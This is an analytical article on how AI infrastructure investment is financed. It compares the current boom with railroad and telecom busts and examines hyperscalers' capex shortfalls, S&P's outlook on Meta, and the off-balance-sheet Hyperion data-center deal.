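Railroads raised money from governments and private investors. According to a Brookings commentary, the federal government gave land grants and long-term loans to the companies building the transcontinental line. Railroads also sold bonds and shares, many of them to Europeans. The journalist Derek Thompson contrasts this with AI, which the richest private companies have mostly paid for themselves. The contrast is weakening as those companies turn to outside lenders.

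Jay Cooke's bank, the main seller of bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway, could not find enough buyers by 1873 and failed that September. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, blames the failure for the bankruptcy of more than 100 railroads and a five-year depression. A single bank could hardly have done so much damage if the railroads had been sound. Many had borrowed against traffic that had not yet arrived, and they needed new money before their lines could pay for themselves. They hit a cash-flow wall, in the sense used for Alder, when investors stopped lending.

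More crashes followed in the early 1880s and the 1890s. According to an interview published by Thompson, most of the period's busts stemmed from the railroads. Shareholders often lost everything, and bondholders had to accept lower interest or swap their bonds for shares. But the trains usually kept running, because courts appointed managers to operate the bankrupt lines. The Northern Pacific went bankrupt in 1875, completed its line to the Pacific coast in 1883 and went bankrupt again in 1893. Farmers and manufacturers used the track throughout, regardless of who owned it.

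Telecom companies in the 1990s relied on private money. They sold shares and bonds, borrowed from banks, and bought equipment on credit from makers such as Lucent and Nortel. Internet traffic grew quickly, but several companies laid fiber along the same routes and together built far more than anyone needed. The newsletter writer vedanjanam, in *Financed Like Utilities*, puts the losses at some $2 trillion and the share of fiber in use at about 3%. Much of that $2 trillion was probably the fall in share prices rather than unpaid debt, but lenders and equipment makers lost heavily too. WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, had overstated its profits and went bankrupt in 2002.

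New owners then bought many of the networks for a small fraction of what they cost to build. Because they had invested so little, they could charge low prices and still profit. The spare fiber later carried much of the traffic from online video and cloud computing.

The interstate highway boom ended without a comparable crash. Federal fuel taxes paid for most of the construction, so no lender depended on a particular road attracting enough drivers. That suggests the danger comes less from the size of a boom than from debts that borrowers can repay only if demand grows fast.

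### What do these precedents show about AI?

The June BIS report, as described by Fortune (2026), compared AI to the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway bubble of the 1840s and the dot-com boom, all of which ended in recession. These are good warnings that investors can lose money even when the technology they finance is useful. But the comparison cannot establish how likely a crash is, because it leaves out booms that faded quietly.

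*The AI investment race* offers a reason to expect overbuilding. In its model, AI firms compete for a few dominant positions, and each invests more than the technology's benefits to society justify. With numbers from company accounts and disclosed deals, the model puts investment at about 1.5 times the efficient level, or around three times if demand responds less to price. It also predicts that larger booms will end in deeper busts.

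That last prediction has only limited historical support. In the booms sampled in *Financing the AI boom*, GDP growth was on average more than one percentage point lower one year after the boom ended than during it. The sharpest fall came after the dot-com boom, which was small relative to GDP. The bulletin also found little evidence that investment booms raised growth over the following five years, even when new technology drove them. Neither result is strong, because the sample has only about half a dozen cases from three or four countries.

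Furman's model gives a milder forecast. If the data center boom ended and AI companies' stock market gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, not enough to cause a recession. The effect is small partly because many of the lost sales would be imports. But Furman cautions that this is only one model, and a large fall in share prices or hidden debt could make the damage worse than past booms suggest, according to the bulletin. Much would also depend on whether banks suffered.

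The comparison with earlier booms is least reassuring about what a bust would leave behind. Fiber and track could go unused for years and still be valuable. Faster AI chips displace older ones every two or three years, and nobody yet knows what a used one is worth, according to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Even if the hardware lasted five years and companies spent the same amount on it each year from 2025 to 2032, it would retain only about 31% of its original cost by the end of 2032. The buildings and grid connections would last much longer, but they make up only about a third of a campus's cost. Someone who bought a bankrupt data center several years into a slump would get a useful building with a power supply, but would probably have to buy new computers for it.

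## Why does AI investment now exceed the big technology companies' own cash flow?

The five hyperscalers' operating cash flow is still growing, but their capital spending has grown much faster. That spending rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, or about a third a year, and is on course to double to more than $800 billion in 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh writes in the September draft that this would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

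Until recently, capex took a much smaller share of operating cash flow. In January 2026, the BIS's *Financing the AI boom* reported that the same five companies' free cash flow had recently fallen below their capex, which means capex had passed 50% of operating cash flow. The share was still under 100% in 2025. If capex comes to $800 billion in 2026, the $93.4 billion shortfall projected by EconoTimes implies operating cash flow of about $707 billion and a share of about 113%.

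### The five companies compared

The combined figure does not show the large differences between companies. The table, which excludes Oracle, uses company results for the quarter that ended in September 2026 and forecasts for Meta from the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings.

| Company | Capex as a share of operating cash flow | Capex in 2026 | Capex in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 125% (year to September) | about $220 billion | "significantly" higher |
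| Alphabet | 89% (year to September); 121% (third quarter) | about $200 billion | about $300 billion |
| Meta | about 119% (2026, from S&P's forecasts) | $135–145 billion | no guidance; S&P expects over $225 billion |
| Microsoft | below 100% | about $170 billion | no figure yet |

Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the year to September, so its net purchases of property and equipment were about $210.7 billion. A year earlier they were $115.9 billion, or 89% of operating cash flow. Operating cash flow grew 29% in the year, but purchases grew 82%. Not all of this spending is on AI, as the $220 billion planned for 2026 also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

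Alphabet's free cash flow went from a comfortable surplus to a deficit within a year. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, gives the company's capex for five quarters. We can calculate its operating cash flow for the middle three from its other reported totals.

| Alphabet, in billions of dollars | Operating cash flow | Capex | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
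| Q3 2025 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 49% |
| Q4 2025 | 52.4 | 27.9 | 53% |
| Q1 2026 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 78% |
| Q2 2026 | 39.0 | 44.9 | 115% |
| Q3 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | 121% |

Alphabet's operating income rose 30% in the third quarter even as its free cash flow fell further below zero. As with the invented company Alder, the main reason is depreciation. Alphabet deducted $8.4 billion of depreciation from its profit in the quarter, about a sixth of what it spent on new assets.

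Part of the third-quarter deficit may be temporary. Alphabet's operating cash flow fell 13% from a year earlier, largely because $17.4 billion went into items such as unpaid customer bills, tax payments and inventory. Without those items, capex would have taken about 86% of operating cash flow. But the inventory is partly an AI cost. It grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months, while Alphabet was selling complete systems built around its own AI chips. To meet its plan for 2026, Alphabet also needs to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, which is more than its third-quarter operating cash flow would have been even without those items.

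Microsoft is the exception. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expects free cash flow to stay positive through the fiscal year ending in June 2027 (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening financial divide, with some of Microsoft's rivals turning more heavily to capital markets. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, less than analysts expected, but Hood blamed the shortfall on outside suppliers' delays in delivering capacity. She expects spending to exceed $50 billion in the following quarter. These spending figures include finance leases, long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, so they aren't strictly comparable with Amazon's or Alphabet's.

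Oracle's spending is harder to estimate. The other four companies' plans for 2026 add up to about $730 billion, so Oracle would have to spend roughly $70 billion for the five to reach $800 billion. Oracle is by far the smallest of the five, so spending that much would strain it much more than it would strain Microsoft.

### Will the gap widen in 2027?

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will probably spend about $1 trillion in total in 2027. If Alphabet spends $300 billion, Meta spends the $225 billion that S&P expects, Microsoft keeps to $50 billion a quarter and Oracle spends $70 billion, they would reach that total even if Amazon spends no more than in 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion would also require roughly that much in 2027 if spending rose by the same amount each year, although the two figures do not cover quite the same spending.

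The five companies would need about 30% more operating cash flow in 2027 to keep the shortfall at its 2026 level. Amazon's grew almost that fast in the year to September, but Alphabet's grew only 13% in the first nine months of 2026.

The companies keep raising their spending because their cloud businesses are selling nearly all the computing capacity they can install. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% in the third quarter, Microsoft's Azure grew 48%, and Google Cloud's revenue doubled. Hood said that demand still exceeded supply. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, quotes the analyst Luke Lango, who thought Alphabet had plenty of customers but had difficulty paying for the buildout. That seems right for the three large cloud companies in late 2026, but less clearly so for Meta, which mostly uses its computers for its own products. Strong demand for computing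 today also doesn't establish that the customers' own businesses will earn enough to keep paying for it.

### How the companies cover the gap

In the third quarter, Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of notes and sold $12.4 billion of new shares, together about four and a half times the $9.1 billion by which its capex exceeded its operating cash flow. It bought back no stock, as Rijo notes, though it had a year earlier. In June it had announced a share sale of $84.8 billion, including $10 billion from Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway. Raising money early makes sense for a company that plans to spend 50% more in 2027, but it makes the quarterly deficit a poor guide to how much Alphabet is raising from investors.

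Microsoft still returned $10.2 billion to investors through dividends and share repurchases in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, according to its *FY27 Q1* earnings release. It could reduce those payments to free up cash before it had to borrow.

In *Financing the AI boom*, BIS economists expected a shift to debt. They thought that selling shares might be neither timely nor cheap, because AI companies' market values were volatile and new shares dilute existing owners' stakes. It is therefore surprising that Alphabet sold shares while it could still borrow. The economists' concern may still prove justified, since Alphabet's share price fell sharply in October and a company that sells shares at a lower price gives up a larger stake to raise the same money.

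Borrowing has grown as well. Research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, cited by 第一财经, found that AI-related companies' share of US investment-grade corporate bond issuance rose from about 2% in 2023 to about 10% in the first half of 2026. That share is not alarming by itself, but it means that a pension fund with a broad portfolio of these bonds is now lending to the AI buildout, even if its managers have no view on AI.

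The BIS economists found that private credit funds' outstanding loans to AI-related companies had risen from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8% of all their lending. They estimated that the total could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. Their definition of AI-related includes big data and cloud technology firms, so most of the borrowers are probably much weaker than Alphabet or Microsoft. The average loan was $169 million, compared with $90 million in other sectors. Only about a fifth of the funds had lent to such companies, and these loans made up about 5% of the average fund's lending.

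AI companies paid almost the same interest rates on the loans as other private credit borrowers, 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate compared with 6.1. The BIS economists thought this conflicted with AI companies' high share prices, and that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating future profits. The high share prices and ordinary loan rates can partly be reconciled, because shareholders profit from a spectacular success while lenders receive only the agreed interest. Still, a business with such uncertain prospects would normally pay lenders more than an average borrower does, but AI companies were paying about the same.

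Morgan Stanley expected more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed over 2025–2028 to come from sources other than the hyperscalers' own cash flow, according to an estimate Van Nieuwerburgh cited in March. That is more than $1.45 trillion, or an average of more than $360 billion a year. The five companies' projected shortfall for 2026 is only about a quarter of that annual average.

The two figures measure different things, so both can be reasonable. The five companies' operating cash flow has covered more than 90% of their combined capex for 2025 and 2026, but they also need cash for dividends, acquisitions and reserves. More importantly, capex leaves out much of the cost of the data centers they lease. The shortfall therefore understates how much outside money the buildout uses, perhaps by a wide margin. Morgan Stanley's split is also a forecast from 2025.

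### S&P's warning to Meta

Leases are central to the clearest warning so far from a rating agency. On October 30, S&P changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative, which signals that its next move is more likely to be a downgrade. It kept the rating at AA-, the fourth-highest grade on its scale. Estrada (2026), in *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks*, reports for Fortune that S&P expects the following:

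| S&P's forecast for Meta, in billions of dollars | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | 140 | over 225 | 252 |
| Free operating cash flow | −22 | −71 | −39 |
| Implied operating cash flow | 118 | about 154 | 213 |

The last row is the sum of the first two. S&P's figures imply that Meta's operating cash flow will grow by about 80% in two years, but Meta would still run short by $132 billion over the three years because S&P expects capex to rise so much. In 2027, capex would be about 146% of operating cash flow, a higher share than in Amazon's or Alphabet's latest figures.

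S&P had previously expected Meta to spend much less, forecasting $163 billion for 2027 and $178 billion for 2028, with free cash flow turning positive again in 2028 (Rijo, 2026, *Meta faces S&P downgrade as 2027 AI capex forecast tops $225bn*). Meta had not announced anything that accounts for the whole increase. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, said in October that planning for 2027 was at an early stage. S&P raised its forecasts partly because it had become less confident that Meta would limit its spending. The $71 billion is therefore a rating agency's estimate of a budget that Meta has not yet set, and it could change substantially once the company gives guidance.

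Meta's own figure for its free cash flow deficit in the third quarter was only $2.12 billion, according to Reuters' *S&P revises Meta outlook to 'negative'* (2026). S&P's forecast of minus $22 billion for 2026 would require a much larger deficit in the fourth quarter, unless S&P defines free cash flow more strictly than Meta does.

Meta's S&P credit rating depends mainly on its debt relative to its earnings. S&P adds lease obligations to ordinary debt and divides the sum by a year's earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. This ratio was about 0.1 in 2025. S&P expects it to pass 1.0, the limit for the current rating, as early as 2027 and to reach 1.3 in 2028. It also wants Meta's AI products to cover their costs by 2028. On S&P's forecasts, Meta would exceed the debt limit and still be short of cash in 2028, so to keep its rating it probably has to spend less or earn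 more than S&P expects.

S&P also thinks Meta has fewer ways than its competitors to earn back its investment. The competitors can rent spare computing capacity to AI developers and other businesses, while Meta is relying on better advertising and new products such as its Muse assistant. A Meta spokesperson told Estrada that the investments were already increasing engagement and advertisers' returns. Better advertising may help Meta without bringing in enough to cover spending on this scale.

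A one-step downgrade would lower Meta's rating to A+, still five steps above the lowest investment grade, and would have little direct effect on its ability to borrow. It would matter more as a signal to the landlords and lenders who have financed data centers relying on Meta's promise to pay rent.

### Could the companies simply spend less?

The hyperscalers can afford to borrow to cover the shortfall. The BIS economists found that the five hyperscalers had historically carried much less debt, relative to their assets, than other US companies. If they borrowed the entire $93.4 billion shortfall for 2026 at 5%, the interest would be about $4.7 billion a year, less than 1% of their operating cash flow. Even for Meta, S&P forecasts debt of 1.3 times annual earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation, or about 16 months of those earnings. Nothing in these figures suggests that the four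 largest hyperscalers are close to defaulting.

The hyperscalers could balance their cash flow by building less, without stopping altogether. Amazon could have done it over the year to September by spending 20% less, and Alphabet could have done it in the third quarter by spending 18% less. Meta would have to spend almost a third less in 2027 than S&P forecasts. These would be large cuts for the companies' suppliers and customers, but the hyperscalers would still be spending more than they did in 2025.

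About 75% of Microsoft's capex now goes to short-lived assets such as chips, up from half a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). A company can usually postpone an order for chips more easily than it can abandon a half-built campus. But chips also need replacing sooner, so Microsoft would have to resume buying them within a few years to maintain its current capacity.

Existing contracts limit how quickly the companies can cut investment. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments. Paid in equal amounts over six years, that would be $180 billion a year, almost exactly Alphabet's operating cash flow for the past year. Some of the commitments run past 2031, and Alphabet's cash flow will probably grow in the meantime, but the company still has much less freedom than its low debt suggests.

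The cloud companies have also promised computing to customers. Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted commercial revenue still to come at the end of September, 73% more than a year earlier. Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of $578 billion, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流"烧穿了"！亚马逊电话会*. The companies must supply the computing to collect this money, so a deep cut in capex would also reduce their revenue. The contracts make the spending look safer if the customers can pay, but some customers are AI firms with uncertain finances. Anthropic alone has committed to paying Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity.

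Competition may make it harder for the companies to cut spending than their contracts do. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that AI was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, that Amazon had to invest to keep its lead, and that it could afford to. He expects Amazon's cloud revenue to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If Amazon cut spending while Microsoft and Google kept investing, customers who could not get capacity from Amazon would go to them. A company can believe that the industry is building too much and still have good reason to keep building, much as the model in *The AI investment race* predicts. Consistent with this, S&P stopped assuming that Meta would restrain its spending, even though Meta could still do so.

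Shareholders may change this calculation, because executives whose pay and reputation depend on the share price have reason to notice how investors react to spending. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading when it reported its results, a loss of over $280 billion in market value. Capital spending was only part of the reason, as growth in search advertising was also disappointing. Amazon's shares fell 7% after hours as investors worried about its use of cash, while those of Microsoft, which still has positive free cash flow, rose about 2.5%.

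The market strategist Ed Yardeni, whom Estrada cites, argues that limits on capital, electricity and political support could make the boom last longer. That is plausible if the limits slow all the companies at about the same time, because none of them would lose customers by spending less. It is less likely if investors restrain only the weaker companies and leave Microsoft free to take their business.

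## How does outside money pay for a data center?

Van Nieuwerburgh's main example of a hyperscaler renting a data center from outside investors is Hyperion, the campus Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The investors put in a little of their own money and borrow the rest. Meta has promised the lenders so much that the deal resembles a loan to Meta, but almost none of it counts as Meta's debt.

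### The Hyperion deal

Meta owned the whole project until October 2025, when it sold 80% to funds run by Blue Owl Capital, a firm that specializes in private credit. Van Nieuwerburgh put the price at about $2.5 billion in his March draft. The joint venture, which he calls Beignet, then borrowed $27 billion against about $30 billion of assets, at an interest rate of 6.58%. S&P rated the debt A+, one grade below Meta's AA-. Van Nieuwerburgh describes the debt as the largest single investment-grade corporate issue in US history. The asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, according to Fortune (2025).

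The outside money pays for a campus of about 2 GW, excluding its computers. Meta (2025) put the development cost at about $27 billion, covering the buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and network connections. This supports the paper's estimate that buildings and power cost $13 billion per GW, or $26 billion for 2 GW. At the paper's prices, the computers would cost another $56 billion, which Meta has to find elsewhere. The outside money covers about a third of the cost of a working campus.

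Accounts of the deal differ on some details. The $2.5 billion price is close to 80% of the $3 billion left after subtracting the debt from the assets. But Meta announced that Blue Owl's funds had contributed about $7 billion in cash and that Meta had received about $3 billion. The figures are consistent if part of the $7 billion was borrowed, and Meta said that debt would fund some of Blue Owl's capital. Longport's *Implicit Guarantee" but "Not Consolidated"!*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes Beignet Investor as the holding company for Blue Owl's 80%, not as the joint venture itself. If that is right, Meta owns no part of the borrower.

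It is also unclear why the loan is $30 billion when Blue Owl's 80% share of the development cost is only about $21.6 billion. Interest may explain most of the difference, since the leases do not start until 2029 and interest until then comes to roughly $6.4 billion. If the bonds also pay that interest, part of the $30 billion is cash set aside for lenders. The finished buildings would then cover less of the debt than the 90% ratio implies, and lenders would depend even more on Meta's promises.

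Those promises matter because the companies in the structure are bankruptcy-remote, meaning that a parent company's other creditors could not seize the campus if the parent failed. The separation also limits the lenders, whose only claim on Meta's advertising income is through the contracts Meta has signed with the project.

### What did Meta promise?

Meta will be the only tenant, under five consecutive four-year leases from 2029 to 2049, when the bonds mature. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that Meta had committed to all five, but Meta says it has a first term of four years with options to extend. Leases on data centers this large usually last at least 10 years, according to Bisnow, a real estate news outlet. A lender would not normally lend until 2049 if the only tenant could leave in 2033.

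Meta solved this problem with a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the campus is worth less than an agreed amount when Meta leaves. For example, if the guaranteed value in 2037 were $20 billion and the campus sold for $14 billion after Meta left, Meta would owe $6 billion. It would owe nothing if the campus sold for $22 billion. The real guarantee caps what Meta could owe, and it applies separately to different parts of the campus, since Meta can give up some buildings and keep others.

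The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years, which covers all four dates on which Meta could decline to renew. If Meta renews on the last of those dates, it owes rent until the bonds mature. Together, the short leases and the guarantee protect lenders nearly as well as a 20-year lease would.

Meta also took on most of the construction risk. The leases start on June 1, 2029, according to *Study*, by the investment newsletter findvalue23, which took the terms from S&P's report.

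| If this happens | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Construction costs exceed 105% of the budget | Meta pays the excess |
| The campus opens late | Meta pays full rent and gets credits back gradually |
| Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than the guaranteed amount | Meta, up to the cap |
| The loss is larger than the cap | Blue Owl's funds, then the bondholders |
| Meta cannot pay | Blue Owl's funds, then the bondholders |

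The last two rows show the main risks that Meta has passed to others. Neither is likely while Meta remains this strong, so S&P could rate the bonds close to Meta's own debt. S&P has a negative outlook on Meta, which makes a downgrade more likely, and a downgrade would probably lower the rating on the bonds too.

### Why doesn't Meta's balance sheet show these obligations?

A company has to include another entity's debts in its own accounts if it controls that entity, even if it owns only a small share. Meta says it does not control the Hyperion venture, because it lacks the power to direct the activities that matter most to the venture's economic performance. That is debatable, since Meta manages the construction and the property and will be the only tenant.

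Meta's auditor, EY, approved the accounts but listed this decision as a critical audit matter, the label for an especially difficult judgment. The label does not mean that EY thought Meta was wrong. *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion piece in the capital markets magazine IFR, says the decision was borderline and that investors should treat it that way.

Leaving out the venture's debt matters more because Meta's balance sheet also leaves out its own promises to the venture. A lease counts as a liability only once the tenant can use the building, so no Hyperion lease will appear before 2029. Even then, Meta would record only the first four years, a fifth of the period the lenders are relying on, and would add later terms only when renewal became likely enough. The guarantee is treated similarly, since a company records a liability for one only if it will probably have to pay, as the investment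 research firm New Constructs explains.

On the Brookings podcast, as translated by 许, Van Nieuwerburgh said Meta has to record either obligation only if its probability reaches 70%. If Meta has a 60% chance of renewing and a 40% chance of leaving and paying under the guarantee, it will certainly owe something, but neither obligation appears on its balance sheet. He calls this a "probability vacuum". According to the March draft, the understatement lasts until Meta either renews or has to pay under the guarantee, which on these lease dates would be 2033 at the earliest.

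The claim that Meta must owe either further rent or a guarantee payment is slightly exaggerated, because Meta would owe neither if it left when the campus was worth more than the guaranteed amount. But Meta is most likely to leave if the world has too many data centers, and the campus would probably sell for a low price then. The criticism therefore holds in the cases that matter most to lenders.

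Meta does disclose the size of the risk elsewhere. Its 2025 annual report put its maximum exposure over the life of the deal at $45.95 billion, about 1.7 times the value of the bonds. That figure is not a forecast. Still, IFR questions how a project can be off Meta's balance sheet when Meta is so clearly at risk.

### How much can go wrong before lenders lose money?

With $27 billion of debt on $30 billion of assets, a 10% fall in the assets' value removes all of the owners' equity. If lenders had to sell the assets after a 20% fall, they would get $24 billion. Without the guarantee, they would lose $3 billion, or about 11% of what they were owed. At the end of 2025, Meta's own debt was 25% of its debt and book equity combined, so its assets would have had to lose three-quarters of their value to remove all of its equity.

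The project's income also protects lenders. According to 许, the project's debt coverage ratio is about 1.15, so its expected income is about $115 for every $100 it owes lenders. Income can fall about 13% before the project misses a payment. If the venture repaid $27 billion in equal annual installments over the 20 years of leases, it would owe about $2.5 billion a year and take in about $2.8 billion, leaving less than $0.4 billion a year to spare.

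If newer data centers made Hyperion less attractive, the campus could lose enough value to erase the owners' equity on paper, even while Meta kept paying the full rent. Lenders would still receive every payment and might not learn what the campus was worth until a renewal date.

A project with one tenant is also unlikely to lose its income gradually. If Meta gave up a sixth of the campus and the rent fell in proportion, income would drop by about 17%, more than the 13% cushion. The venture would then need another tenant or a payment under the guarantee to reduce its debt. The coverage ratio shows how little spare income the project has, so the lenders depend on Meta's ability to pay.

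### Why does Meta accept a higher interest rate?

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have borrowed the same money directly at an interest rate at least one percentage point lower. On $27 billion, one point adds $270 million a year to the interest bill, raising it from about $1.5 billion to nearly $1.8 billion. Meta pays the difference through higher rent. He estimates the extra cost over the life of the bonds at more than $5 billion, a figure Brown also reports from the September version. That estimate is about right if the venture repays most of the principal at the end, but the total would be somewhat under $5 billion if it repaid the loan gradually.

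He thinks Meta is protecting its share price. Investors value Meta more like a software company, which can grow without buying much, than like a utility or a railroad. In the March draft, Meta's leverage is 25% using the book value of its equity but 4% using the market value, which implies that investors valued its shares at about eight times book value. If heavy borrowing led investors to accept a lower multiple, the loss could easily exceed the extra interest. An added cost of $270 million a year has a present value of roughly $3 billion, equal to a 0.3% fall in the share price of a company worth $1 trillion.

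According to BasisPoint Insight's *Who Owes What and Whose Debt Is It?*, S&P noted that heavy debt on Meta's balance sheet could hurt the company's credit rating and share price. But rating agencies can look beyond the balance sheet, and S&P already adds Meta's lease obligations to its debt. Keeping debt off the balance sheet therefore probably influences S&P less than it influences shareholders who look only at reported debt.

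Meta emphasized the deal's flexibility. The company can leave after four years if its needs change, although the guarantee offsets much of that benefit. If Meta owned the campus outright and sold it at a loss, it would bear the whole loss. Under this deal, its loss on the guarantee is capped, but Blue Owl's funds get most of any gain in the property's value.

IFR doubts that the arrangement was worth the trouble, since Meta did not appear short of borrowing capacity. The magazine also reports that the bonds rose about 10 points when trading began, a gain of some $2.7 billion for the first buyers. For bonds with such long maturities, that rise lowers the yield by about one percentage point. Investors soon treated the bonds almost as if Meta had issued them, which suggests that much of the extra interest was unnecessarily generous pricing rather than payment for extra risk.

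Van Nieuwerburgh's explanation is plausible, but nobody can observe what Meta's share price would have been with another $27 billion of debt on its books. The benefit of keeping that debt off the books also shrinks as more investors learn about the commitments.

### Property trusts, securities and loans against chips

Hyperion is an unusually large example of a common arrangement. Real estate investment trusts also own data centers and rent them to hyperscalers, but they hold many properties, and anyone can buy shares in the listed ones. Property investors have traditionally liked these trusts for their steady rents, but Van Nieuwerburgh finds that their shares have become more sensitive to the stock market. Their beta, the percentage a share tends to move when the whole market moves by 1%, rose from about 0.5 to about 1. Investors who buy data centers to reduce their exposure to technology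 shares may therefore be disappointed.

Securitization turns rents or loan payments from data centers into bonds. A lender can make a mortgage on a data center, combine it with others, sell bonds backed by the payments and use the proceeds to lend again. This brings in investors who would not lend against a single building. But a lender that expects to sell a loan has less reason to check it carefully. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early evidence from the economists Pedro Gete and Amparo Mercader that data center mortgages are moving in this direction. Chicago Booth puts infrastructure and asset-backed securities at about $60 billion, far less than private credit provides.

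Some lenders accept chips as collateral. Chicago Booth estimates that specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets. These loans resemble aircraft finance, but an aircraft keeps its value for much longer. If a chip lasts five years and loses value evenly, it is worth 80% of its purchase price after one year. A lender who advanced 90% of that price would need to recover more than 10% of it in the first year to keep the loan below the chip's value.

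Lenders make such loans because they expect the customer's payments to cover them, with the chips as a backup. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, borrows separately for particular customer contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*, describes one loan facility that covers 90% of the equipment cost for one class of contract, reportedly with Microsoft, and 75% for another, reportedly with OpenAI. On $1 billion of equipment, CoreWeave would have to put in $100 million of its own money for the first class and $250 million for the second.

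A contract with a strong customer protects lenders less than a guarantee from one. CoreWeave's customers have to pay only if it delivers the computing, so a late data center or faulty equipment could leave lenders without income even if the customer is financially healthy. At Hyperion, by contrast, Meta agreed to pay rent despite delays. Sometimes a supplier provides the extra support instead. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy any data center capacity that CoreWeave could not sell through early 2032. This serves much the same purpose as Meta's guarantee, but Nvidia makes the chips, so a downturn that left CoreWeave with unsold capacity would probably hurt Nvidia's sales too.

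Most data center projects carry less debt than Hyperion. Van Nieuwerburgh puts debt at 70–80% of the value of the buildings and power infrastructure in the usual case, so a 20–30% fall in value would eliminate the owners' equity. Morgan Stanley forecasts that debt will fund only about 40% of all hyperscaler investment over 2025–2028. That share is lower because hyperscalers buy much of the computing equipment with their own money, while outside lenders mostly pay for the buildings.

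The forecast still implies substantial lending beyond ordinary building loans. It includes about $800 billion of private credit and $150 billion of structured finance, such as securitized bonds. If buildings and power make up a third of the $2.9 trillion total, loans covering 75% of their cost would total only about $725 billion. Lenders would then have to either put more than $200 billion into chips and other assets or finance more than the usual share of many buildings' cost.

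### How large are the commitments outside the balance sheets?

The rating agency Moody's found that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of total lease commitments, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft. About $660 billion of that, or 68%, was not on their balance sheets. Companies still disclose these commitments in the notes to their accounts, as leases that have not yet started.

Those notes give investors limited help. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), the relevant note to its March accounts, reports $182.88 billion of leases that had not started. They were due to begin between 2026 and 2036 and to last from just over one year to 30 years. The total combines data centers, space in other companies' facilities and some network equipment. The note doesn't list individual buildings or annual rents, so investors cannot work out what Meta would owe if it left a particular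 campus.

By the end of September, Meta's total had reached $355.7 billion, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). That is about $173 billion more than six months earlier. The increase alone equals more than a quarter of the $660 billion that Moody's had counted for the whole group, so Moody's count is now well out of date.

Meta had another $454.5 billion of purchase commitments that it generally cannot cancel. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) gives the same figure. Up to $14.7 billion of possible cloud purchases brought the total to about $825 billion. Meta's balance sheet showed only about $80.9 billion of long-term debt.

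The $825 billion should not simply be added to that debt, because it includes future payments for cloud computing, electricity and the manufacture of headsets and smart glasses, and Meta will receive something in return for each one. Many of the payments are years away, so the amount due in 2027 is more useful for judging Meta's cash needs. That amount is about $121.4 billion, up from $81.7 billion in the filing three months earlier. S&P's forecasts imply operating cash flow of about $154 billion that year, so these contracts alone would take almost four-fifths of it. Some of the payments are already in S&P's capex forecast, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

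### Is there anything wrong with this?

Van Nieuwerburgh said on the podcast that Meta had followed current accounting standards and that he saw no fraud. He objects to the standards themselves and wants the authorities to review them. EY approved Meta's accounts without reservation, and the notes include the company's maximum exposure for Hyperion.

Hyperion uses long-term debt to finance long-lived assets, a match that Van Nieuwerburgh contrasts with subprime funding. The buildings and power equipment should last for much of the time until 2049. The chips will not, but the deal does not finance them. This makes Hyperion safer than a chip-backed loan with the same leverage.

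Even if a data center lasts as long as the debt that financed it, there may be no demand for it in 2041. Hyperion's lenders depend on Meta's guarantee, and Meta's ability to honor several such guarantees at once depends on how well its business is doing. Meta has well over $100 billion of operating cash flow a year, so it could manage the payments on one Hyperion. Paying on many campuses in the same slump would be much harder, and investors cannot easily tell from Meta's accounts how many guarantees it has given or when they could fall due.

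The defense is therefore convincing for this deal on its own, but weaker when many companies use similar arrangements. A footnote is enough when the amount is small relative to the company, but when the commitments are several times the reported debt, investors need enough detail to add them up.

### Later deals

IFR doubted in early 2026 that Hyperion would become a template, because the accounting depended on an auditor accepting a close judgment. Meta has since made a very similar deal with BlackRock for a data center in El Paso, Texas. The ownership is again split 80/20, with $12.5 billion of debt, and Meta will receive about $1 billion to bring the stakes to that split. The leases initially run for four years, with four options to extend, for up to 20 years in total.

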